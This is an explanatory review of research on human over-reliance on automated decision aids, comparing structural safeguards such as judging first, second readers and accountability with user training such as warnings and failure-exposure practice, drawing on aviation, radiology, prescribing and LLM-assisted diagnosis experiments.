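# Reducing over-reliance on automated decision aids: structural safeguards and user training compared

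## What over-reliance is and the two ways of reducing it

A decision aid is a system that recommends, scores, flags or classifies while a person formally makes the decision. Hospitals use such aids to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions and to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and airliners use them to alert pilots to engine fires. These aids are sometimes wrong, and their users often fail to notice. Over-reliance means following or depending on an aid when it is wrong and the user could have found that out. Measures to reduce it fall into two broad groups: structural safeguards, which change the procedure, roles, authority or accountability around the decision, and user training, which changes what the individual user knows and does.

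### A flight task with and without an aid

Much of the early research came from aviation. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator on a desktop computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever a marker on a map passed a waypoint, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, an on-screen panel that announced events and displayed the action to take. The eight trials contained 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted on the other six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate.

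The students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 overall, against 83.68 for those without it. All of the gain came from the 88 events that the aid got right, where the aided students scored 83.03 and the unaided students 71.85. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

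(Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events. Her means do not support that figure, since 2.44 misses out of six leave 59%. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an account of the version that Skitka and her colleagues published in 1999, has 41% and 3% for the misses and some 65% for the wrong directives that students followed, which is probably where the stray number came from.)

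A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the aid, as when a student pressed a button on its instruction while the gauge read normal. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a student overlooked a gauge in the red that the aid had not announced. Both count as over-reliance, because the correct reading was on the same screen and the unaided students almost always caught the unannounced events.

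Automation bias is the habit of using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and it supposedly causes both errors. Many authors treat automation bias and over-reliance as the same thing. For example, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely. The distinction is useful because an experimenter can count cases of over-reliance, whereas automation bias is a claim about the user's thinking.

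The students underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 81% when it announced 94% of events, yet many still followed it. So they already had the most obvious training, a plain warning that the tool makes mistakes, and they believed it.

Professionals make the same errors. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a later questionnaire, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the right procedure but didn't follow it, which is evidence against remedies that only tell people what the right procedure is.

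The best-known figures for radiologists come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to clinics because the product was simulated.

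### Why a remedy needs two scores

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice because it comes from an algorithm. Older papers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) treats the two as opposite forms of badly calibrated trust. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

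An evaluator who tests training only on events where the aid is wrong could report a near-perfect success even if total errors had risen. In Skitka's averages, students with the aid gave 11.18 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events where it was right, and 6.19 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If training persuaded every student to ignore the aid completely, and they then performed like the unaided group, they would make about six fewer errors on the 12 events but about eleven more on the other 88.

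Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Based on these averages, it would break even if it were wrong on roughly one event in five, assuming the students' habits stayed the same. This estimate treats every event as equally important, which pilots would not accept.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree nine patient scenarios each. Every scenario included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software correctly flagged the unsafe medicine in three scenarios, missed it and flagged a safe one instead in another three, and did no checking in the remaining three. The students were told that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check them against a drug reference in the same system.

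| | User follows the aid | User goes against the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | Correct reliance: students caught the unsafe medicine after a true alert (91.7% of scenarios) | Under-reliance: students overrode the true alert (8.3%) |
| Aid is wrong | Over-reliance: students dropped a safe medicine after a false alert (64.3%, commission errors) or missed the unsafe one when no alert came (77.8%, omission errors) | Correct rejection: students kept the safe medicine (35.7%) or caught the unsafe one unprompted (22.2%) |

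To show that errors made with an aid come from over-reliance, an experimenter needs to know how people do on the same cases without it. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 77.8% of scenarios when the alert failed, but they also missed it in 49.1% of scenarios with no software checking, so about half of them would probably have missed it anyway. The failed alert can explain only the difference of 28.7 percentage points. The false alerts look worse by the same comparison, because students left out the safe medicine in only 7.4% of scenarios without checking.

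*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that claimed to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure, and only eight reported under-reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can rise simply because people copy an AI that is usually right. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices.

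A finer method asks people for an answer, shows them the advice, and then lets them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter when the person and the AI start out on different sides, and two ratios follow from them:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

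Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, and a perfectly calibrated person scores 1 on both. The ratios leave out cases where person and AI agree from the start, including those where both are wrong. They also fit monitoring work badly, because a person who overlooks a gauge has given no first answer to compare.

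In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. This requirement is itself one of the structural safeguards, so much of the recent evidence on over-reliance comes from people who were already working under a mild form of safeguard.

Under-reliance can be the larger problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams passed up 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. A general warning to distrust the AI would have targeted the smaller error. But over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

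### The remedies

The main structural safeguards are these:

- Judging first. The user records an answer before the aid shows its own.
- Required verification. The user must check the advice against another source, such as a gauge or a drug reference, before acting on it.
- A second reader. Another person also judges the case. In the strict version, an independent second judgement, that person does not see the first answer.
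- Supervisor approval. The decision takes effect only when someone with more authority signs it off.
- Limits on what the aid may decide. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe one from breast screening. A reader who had already decided to recall a woman for further tests was not to reverse that decision after seeing the software's prompts.
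- Audit. Someone goes back over a sample of past decisions, preferably including those where the user and the aid agreed.
- Accountability. The user has to answer for the decision, for example by justifying it to someone else.

User training comes in fewer forms than structural safeguards. The simplest tells users what the aid does, how often it errs and on which kinds of case. Another warns them about automation bias, their own tendency to trust automated advice too much. Failure-exposure training has users experience real failures of the aid during practice. In practice with feedback, users work through cases and find out after each one whether they were right to follow the aid's advice.

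*Automation bias*, a systematic review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), lists possible remedies of both kinds, including training and emphasising the user's accountability. It also lists changes to the aid's design, such as moving the advice to a different place on the screen, attaching a confidence level to it, or presenting information instead of a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat technical design as a separate category from the user and the organisation. A design change counts as a structural safeguard only when it alters the procedure, so hiding the advice until the user has entered an answer counts, but enlarging the font does not.

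On-screen warnings are harder to classify as structural safeguards or training. In a second experiment in the same report, mainly a comparison of one- and two-person crews, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every directive that half of the participants received. The prompt resembles a procedure because it appears in every case at the moment of decision. But participants could ignore it and carry on, and a sentence in the briefing could have conveyed the same information. Some participants also heard in advance that they *must* verify every directive. This instruction is worded as a rule, but if nobody enforces it, it can only work as training.

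A practical way to sort such cases is to ask what happens when a user ignores the measure. If the system will not proceed, or a colleague is likely to catch the error, the measure is structural. If nothing happens, the measure depends on what the user knows and remembers, so it counts as training.

Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, which Kahn and colleagues discuss, combined the two approaches. The recall concerned Autosteer, a feature that steers the car while the driver remains responsible. Tesla's software update made the visual alerts more prominent and provided for the car to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. Drivers can ignore the alerts but not the suspension.

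Compulsory certification also combines training with a structural safeguard. The course is training, but the rule that nobody may use the tool without passing it is structural. If errors fall afterwards, it may be hard to tell whether the course or the rule reduced them.

Neither family of methods prevents every error. Alberdi and colleagues point out that false prompts take up a user's time and attention. A radiologist working out why the software marked a harmless spot may search the rest of the image less thoroughly and miss a cancer there, without having trusted the software. In their own study of mammogram readers, errors of the kind researchers attribute to automation bias could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool. They object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a complacent user, and so invites more training or a new procedure when the better fix might be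 software that raises fewer false prompts.

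## Why each remedy might work, and how each can fail

### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Alberdi and colleagues object to the picture of a complacent user, but it has a serious theory behind it. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained over-reliance through attention. People have a limited amount of attention, and they move it away from whatever seems to work without it. A pilot who is also talking to air traffic control has little reason to keep reading a gauge that an alarm already covers. Because the alarm is nearly always right, nothing bad happens, and the pilot reads the gauge even less. On this account, omission and commission errors both occur because the user either does not look at the underlying information or looks without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the experiments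 available in 2010 that experts are prone to this as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Competing tasks cannot fully explain automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias even among people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace. The paper also distinguishes weak automation bias, in which the user follows the aid without consulting accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which the user has seen that evidence and follows the aid anyway.

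In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They made 560 estimates with AI assistance, and in 67 of them they dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make these bad switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

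Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the user feels. This is their reply to the possible objection that the pathologists were unsure of themselves, and that it is rational for an unsure person to defer to a system that is usually right. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but still accepts its high-risk label because it has generally been accurate.

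The reply holds for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system in that case. The pathologists may have had no such reason, and they could hardly have known in advance that there would be 29 good switches and 38 bad ones. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, is better evidence. Some players had judged from another player's record that this person was very unlikely to cooperate. Of these players, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

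The two kinds of bias need different remedies. Required verification suits weak bias, since a doctor who has to open the drug reference will see that it contradicts the alert. It does little for a doctor who has already read the reference and assumes the software knows better. Judging first makes the user look at the case, but it has the same limit, since the pathologists who switched had also formed their own assessments.

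For weak bias, Jovchevski and colleagues endorse accountability, which gives people a reason to be careful before they decide. For strong bias, they want tools that interrupt the user's deference to the system. One is a "reflection machine", which prompts the user to consider why the system might have made its recommendation and what else could explain the case. Another is a "defeater", a signal that this particular output may be unreliable and that the user should consult other indicators. Both take time, as Jovchevski and colleagues concede for reflection machines, and a busy user could learn to click through either. Training can also address strong bias if it teaches people which kinds of case the aid gets wrong, although the loan officer already had that knowledge and did not act on it.

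People sometimes defer to a decision aid to protect themselves, even when they are attentive and don't trust it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour well, but preferred to use them because this lowered the professional risk of their decisions. They also describe doctors who may face sanctions for prescribing outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs. Better knowledge of the tool would not change these people's behaviour, because following it would still be safer for them.

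### What a check is worth to the user

A simple formula brings these cases together. A user gains by checking the aid's advice when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the aid is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss the user would bear from an undetected error, and c is the cost of the check in time and effort. Suppose a check finds 60% of errors, an undetected error costs the user 50 units and the check costs 1. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, the check is worth 0.06 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.8, so it pays. At 2% it is worth only 0.6, so it doesn't. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × L), or about 3.3%.

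A better aid therefore weakens the motive to check, and the final decisions may not improve.

| Aid's error rate | Value of a check that costs 1 | Does checking pay? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.8 | Yes | 2.4% |
| 3% | 0.9 | No | 3.0% |
| 2% | 0.6 | No | 2.0% |

Cutting the aid's error rate from 6% to 3% makes the outcome worse, because the user, who had been catching 60% of the errors, stops catching them. Cutting the rate to 2% makes the outcome only slightly better than it was at 6%.

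The table treats checking as all or nothing, but *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the user choose how long to check. In its example, a hidden error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to fix later if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the aid is wrong in more than about 0.85% of cases. Above that threshold, a user who knows how often the aid errs lets errors through at the same rate however good the aid is, because they check for less time as it improves. Quality improves only once the aid is good enough for the user to stop checking altogether.

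Lijo tested parts of this model on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs, so the results at most suggest how people would behave. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make a similar argument about people who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Let the reward for a correct answer be γ, the penalty for a wrong one β and the effort of working it out λ. A rational person then accepts the AI's answer whenever

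P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10, and the effort of answering without the AI counts as a loss of 1, it is rational for someone who knows they are right 85% of the time to accept answers from an AI they know is right only 76% of the time. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reports a related result for advice that arrives before users search for information themselves. The advice can lead them to search less, and their final decision can be worse than it would have been without it, even though they chose the best amount of searching given the effort it takes.

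### What training and structure change

Training mainly changes users' beliefs about how often the aid is wrong (q) and whether checking would reveal the error (d). Structural safeguards mainly change the effort of checking (c) and the user's loss from an undetected error (L). A drug reference that opens beside the alert lowers c, and having to justify a decision to a superior raises L. In the 2% case above, either halving c or doubling L would be enough to make checking worthwhile. This division between training and safeguards is rough, because practice can also make people quicker and better at checking.

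The best argument for training is that an aid's error rate varies from case to case. Suppose the 2% average comes from a 1% error rate on the nine in ten cases that are routine and 11% on the rest. A user who can recognise the unusual cases gains 3.3 from checking each of them, compared with only 0.3 from checking a routine case. Checking only the unusual cases cuts the errors that get through from 2% to about 1.3%. A rule that everyone must check everything would catch more errors, but it would take ten times the effort, most of it wasted on routine cases.

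Accurate training can also backfire. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability, so telling them the true figure would have lowered their estimate of q and given them less reason to look at the gauges. Explaining the errors may not help either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which people trusted an aid more after hearing why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

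Users may also start out trusting the aid too little. In an interview in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), the researcher Alex Moehring describes fact-checkers who sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI's confidence was very high, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. He attributes most of this to overconfidence in their own information.

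In Lijo's model, training that leaves users too distrustful does less harm than training that leaves them too trusting. A user who believes the aid is ten times more reliable than it is incurs nearly five times the loss of one who believes it is ten times less reliable, provided the true error rate is high enough that even the trusting user still checks. But distrustful users in the model only waste time on extra checks, whereas the fact-checkers rejected some correct advice.

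Users learn q slowly from experience with the aid. By the standard statistical bound that Lijo uses, a user would have to check 89 cases in a row and find no errors before concluding, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the 3.3% break-even point. Most people will stop checking long before that. An audit, which is a structural safeguard, can pool cases from many users and so could supply the figures needed for training.

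Structural safeguards can make people check an aid when knowing its error rate doesn't give them enough reason to. Suppose an error would do 500 units of harm to the patient but only 50 to the doctor. If the aid is wrong 2% of the time, a check is worth 6 units to the patient and 0.6 to the doctor, but it takes 1 unit of the doctor's effort. Even a doctor who knows the error rate exactly may then have no selfish reason to check. Most doctors care about their patients, so the real gap is smaller. A compulsory check removes the choice, but a doctor who sees no point in it may glance at the reference and tick the box, and d, the chance that a check catches an error, then falls towards zero.

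Incentives can also backfire. If users must justify every departure from the aid but not their agreement with it, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Holstein and colleagues paid people a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. Limiting the bonus to cases where the AI's confidence was low reduced over-reliance, while offering it on every case led people to put the bonus ahead of accuracy.

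Explanations of the AI's reasoning often reduce over-reliance less than hoped. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its benefit. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem doesn't reduce that effort, so it gives the user no new reason to engage.

### What a second checker adds

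A second reader looks like a way round these problems, since the second person can catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors. If each misses an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss it is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both readers miss if their misses are unrelated, and the second is the increase when their misses overlap more than that. At r = 1 the formula reduces to p, so the second reader catches nothing the first missed.

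| Arrangement | Each person misses | Correlation (r) | Error gets past everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40% | – | 40% |
| Two checkers, unrelated misses | 40% | 0 | 16% |
| Two checkers, related misses | 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Two checkers, related misses and less effort | 50% | 0.5 | 37.5% |

On its own, correlation between two checkers' errors takes away half of the benefit that independent checkers would bring. The correlation can come from the case itself, such as a tumour faint enough for anyone to overlook, from shared training, or from the aid. If both readers see the same reassuring output, hiding the first reader's answer from the second won't make their judgements independent. To keep the correlation low, an organisation should let at least one reader judge before seeing the aid's advice. A supervisor's approval is especially far from independent when the supervisor sees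 both the advice and a junior colleague's agreement with it.

People are poor at allowing for such overlap. In another of Moehring's studies, more than 225 radiologists used an AI that, on its own, outperformed about three-quarters of them working without it, yet on average it did not make them more accurate. They gave the AI's readings too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, even though they came from the same X-rays the radiologists were looking at. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did worse with it than without it. A manager who counts two signatures as two independent checks is making the same mistake.

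The last row of the table adds social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share responsibility. According to the theory, people try less hard when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when their own contribution seems unnecessary. If the second reader's presence raises each person's miss rate from 40% to 50%, the pair misses 37.5% of errors, compared with 40% for one person working alone, so the organisation pays a second person for almost no gain. Once each person's miss rate reaches about 52.5%, the pair does worse than one person working alone.

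Even users who aren't lazy may loaf, because a colleague's checks make their own less valuable. With the aid that is wrong 6% of the time, a check was worth 1.8 to a user working alone. If a colleague will independently catch 60% of whatever the first user misses, only 40% of the first user's catches change the outcome, so the check is worth 0.72, less than the effort it takes. The colleague can reason the same way about the first user. Recording each person's answer separately should help, because each is then accountable for their own misses even if the other catches them.

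A second checker can also add to under-reliance. Suppose each person wrongly rejects 10% of correct advice and either of them can block a decision. Together they will block 19% of correct advice if their mistakes are unrelated, or 14.5% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Checkers who err independently catch more of the aid's errors but also raise more false alarms, which someone has to resolve.

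### Training, structure or both

Holstein and colleagues argue most firmly for structural safeguards. They would change the incentives instead of training users, because even fully informed, rational people can over-rely on AI. Their formula shows that training cannot be enough when effort is burdensome. Training may still help, though, because the formula assumes users who already know how accurate they and the AI are. Moehring's fact-checkers and radiologists did not use the AI as such users would. He suggests both teaching people to combine probabilities better and building AI tools that look for what people are likely to miss.

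Another view is that the two remedies depend on each other. The clearest example is intelligence analysts using AI to advise a government on going to war. Analysts who don't know what data the system learned from cannot tell which of its recommendations to question, so they need training. But trained analysts may become overconfident, and their training goes out of date as the tools change. Someone therefore also needs to be assigned to object, such as a red team, a group that attacks an assessment to expose its weaknesses. Its objections achieve little unless senior officials are willing to hear them. An obscure red team has no influence, while one too close to the people it challenges may come to share their views. This argument is plausible, but it rests on precedents from intelligence work and doesn't establish how much each part contributes.

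Researchers who study cognitive bias in general have the same dispute and have not settled it. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two tested debiasing, which covers training, warnings and feedback. Sixty-two tested choice architecture, which rearranges the options or the information so that people choose better without extra effort. Six combined the two approaches, and none of the 100 compared them directly. Comparing results across separate experiments is risky, because 72% of the debiasing studies took place in laboratories, against 39% of the choice-architecture studies, and the debiasing studies were much smaller on average (232 participants against 2,254).

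Fasolo and colleagues expect debiasing to work better for complex or unfamiliar decisions, partly because some training carries over to new problems. In one study, training through an interactive game reduced several biases for up to three months. They expect choice architecture to work better for stable, simple decisions where a designer already knows the best option and can, for example, make it the default.

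These proposals apply only partly to decision aids. When an aid is wrong, nobody has identified the best option in advance, and the aid's recommendation already works much like a default. Many structural safeguards also fall outside the review's definition of choice architecture because they demand more effort from the user. The six experiments that combined the two approaches do not clearly support using them together. Training helped in one that also changed how information appeared, but it did not have the desired effect in another that changed the structure of the decision.

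## Experiments that train the user

Experiments on user training differ mainly in whether trainees experience the aid's failures or are only told about them. A laboratory in Berlin ran the main experiments in which trainees experience failures.

### Practice with failures

The Berlin experiments used the same simulated task. The participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally runs itself, and must handle faults such as a leaking valve. A decision aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault, names the cause and proposes a repair. The participant can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each visible for only ten seconds. Meanwhile, the participant must record a reading every minute and click on an icon that appears at random.

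In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey included rare failures of the aid in some participants' training. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more than the others did, though still not perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that exposure to failures increases checking, but weak evidence that it prevents commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, five participants (21%) followed it, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). These five had generally checked less than the rest, but five errors are too few to compare the two kinds of training. With 12 people in each group, a split at least as uneven as four to one would arise by chance about a third of the time.

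The laboratory's other 2008 experiment, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also looked at omission errors. The 23 engineering students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid and then worked with it for 100 minutes. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults for about half of the students. The experimenter gave all the students feedback on how many faults they had detected.

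During the test, the aid gave no alarm for the tenth fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced such failures during practice. The second group had also checked the instruments more often while no alarm was on (19.06 clicks a minute against 14.43).

When the aid stayed silent again, on fault 13, 22.2% of the warned students and 18.2% of those who had practised missed the fault, so the difference had almost disappeared. By then the warned students had also experienced a failure, and they seem to have learned as much from it as the others had from practice. The advantage of practice is that the first failure happens in training, where it does no harm.

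The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Practice with silent failures had not protected against wrong advice. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) had found the reverse pattern after practice with wrong diagnoses.

| Failures during practice | Checking of the aid's diagnoses | Checking while no alarm was on |
|---|---|---|
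| Wrong diagnoses (2006) | Increased | No change |
| Unannounced faults (2008) | No change | Increased |

The students apparently treated the alarm and the diagnosis as two separate tools, and a failure of one did not make them doubt the other. Bahner and colleagues had expected this and argue that training must include failures of every main function. That is feasible for an aid with two functions but would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which can get a dose wrong, overlook an allergy or invent a reference. Trainers may not know all the ways a chatbot fails.

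The best evidence that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors comes from *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), which tested 88 engineering students on the same task. All the students had passed a test in diagnosing faults by hand. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so anyone who followed the advice could see that it had failed. The aid then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

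| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4% of the students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Everyone had received the warning, so the difference measures what the experience added to the warning. The earlier failure and the one in the test were both wrong diagnoses, which probably explains why the experience worked here when practice with silent alarms had not.

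The five correct diagnoses took half an hour and the 20 took two hours. Both errors in the group with an earlier failure came after the longer period. This could be an early sign that the lesson fades, but two errors are too few to establish that. These students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, without reaching the level of the students who had seen no failure. Their checking stayed high throughout, at 97.4% of the readings they needed against 92.0% in the other group, with no statistically detectable increase in the time they took.

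A student who has just seen the aid fail may also guess that the session contains another failure. Users of a reliable aid in a hospital or a cockpit may go for months without noticing a failure. Both experiments tested students within hours of the failure, so they cannot show whether the effect would last for months. The game-based training that Fasolo and colleagues described worked for up to three months, but it addressed general biases, not the use of a particular aid.

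Counting checks can also exaggerate the effect of training, because people can keep to the checking routine they were taught and still have little chance of finding an error. In their 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues report the 88-student experiment again, along with another in which 56 students worked by hand or with one of three versions of the aid. In this second experiment, 18 students followed the first wrong diagnosis they met, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading did not fit the diagnosis, whereas those who missed it spent no longer on the readings than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it were still cross-checking as they had been trained to, but had stopped paying attention to what they saw. In the 88-student experiment, five of the 11 students who followed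 the final wrong diagnosis had also looked at all the evidence against it.

Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so their results provide only one of the two scores needed to evaluate a remedy.

These findings partly conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They are consistent with it if "prevent" means eliminate, since a few students still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail. But errors fell from nine to two among groups of 44, a reduction large enough to matter to an organisation choosing between remedies.

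### Warnings and short instructions

Giving a warning takes far less effort than running a training session with staged failures. The Berlin students who received only a warning did badly, but the experimenters used the warning as the baseline and did not compare it with no warning. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues made that comparison in *Check the box!* (2023) with 93 participants, most of them psychology students.

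The participants played personnel managers filling two jobs. For each job they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants had to open the applicants' individual pages to discover these errors.

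One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they must check all the relevant information before deciding. A third read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. Everyone began the task straight after reading, when the instructions were most likely to be fresh in their minds.

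The warning led to more checking on some measures. In the first task, the warned participants opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group with only the description. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. But the groups differed significantly on only four of the 18 such measures Kupfer and colleagues recorded across the two tasks.

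The warned participants did not choose better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best candidates in both tasks, while the group without a warning picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Every group averaged more than four out of five, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, as Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge.

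The warned participants may also have looked in the wrong place. In the second task, their checking increased significantly only for the chatbot transcripts, but the dashboard's errors were visible in the applicants' professional details. Participants who examined those details more chose better applicants (the correlations for time, clicks and pages ranged from 0.28 to 0.49), although careful people may both check more and choose better. A warning that doesn't indicate where an aid makes mistakes leaves users to guess what to check.

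The warning had a clearer effect on how participants judged their own decisions. Those who were warned rated the quality of their decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the group without a warning, even though their decisions were no better. An employer who evaluated such a warning by asking staff whether it had helped would therefore probably overestimate its benefit.

Telling participants that they were responsible made them feel more responsible, but it did not significantly increase their checking or improve their choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little. This result is weak evidence about accountability at work, where a bad hiring decision has consequences for the person who made it.

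The wording of a warning may matter. Kupfer and colleagues cite Skitka's crew experiment, in which participants who learned about automation bias did better than those who only saw a prompt to verify. They also recommend repeating warnings regularly and, as a stronger measure, suggest programming deliberate errors into the working system and pointing them out whenever users overlook them. This would make failure-exposure training part of the job and could stop its effect from fading. They did not test the idea. A planted error could affect a real applicant unless someone prevented it, and users who kept meeting errors might start to reject good recommendations.

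### A 20-hour course for doctors

A longer course can explain how the technology works, not just that it fails. Chiang and Yin (2022) ran experiments on how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their reliance on it. Professionals, unlike laypeople, can also check the advice against what they know about the subject.

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in a trial that NEJM AI published in 2026. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered the capabilities of large language models, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three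 of the six recommendations.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, and the adjusted difference is 14.0. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

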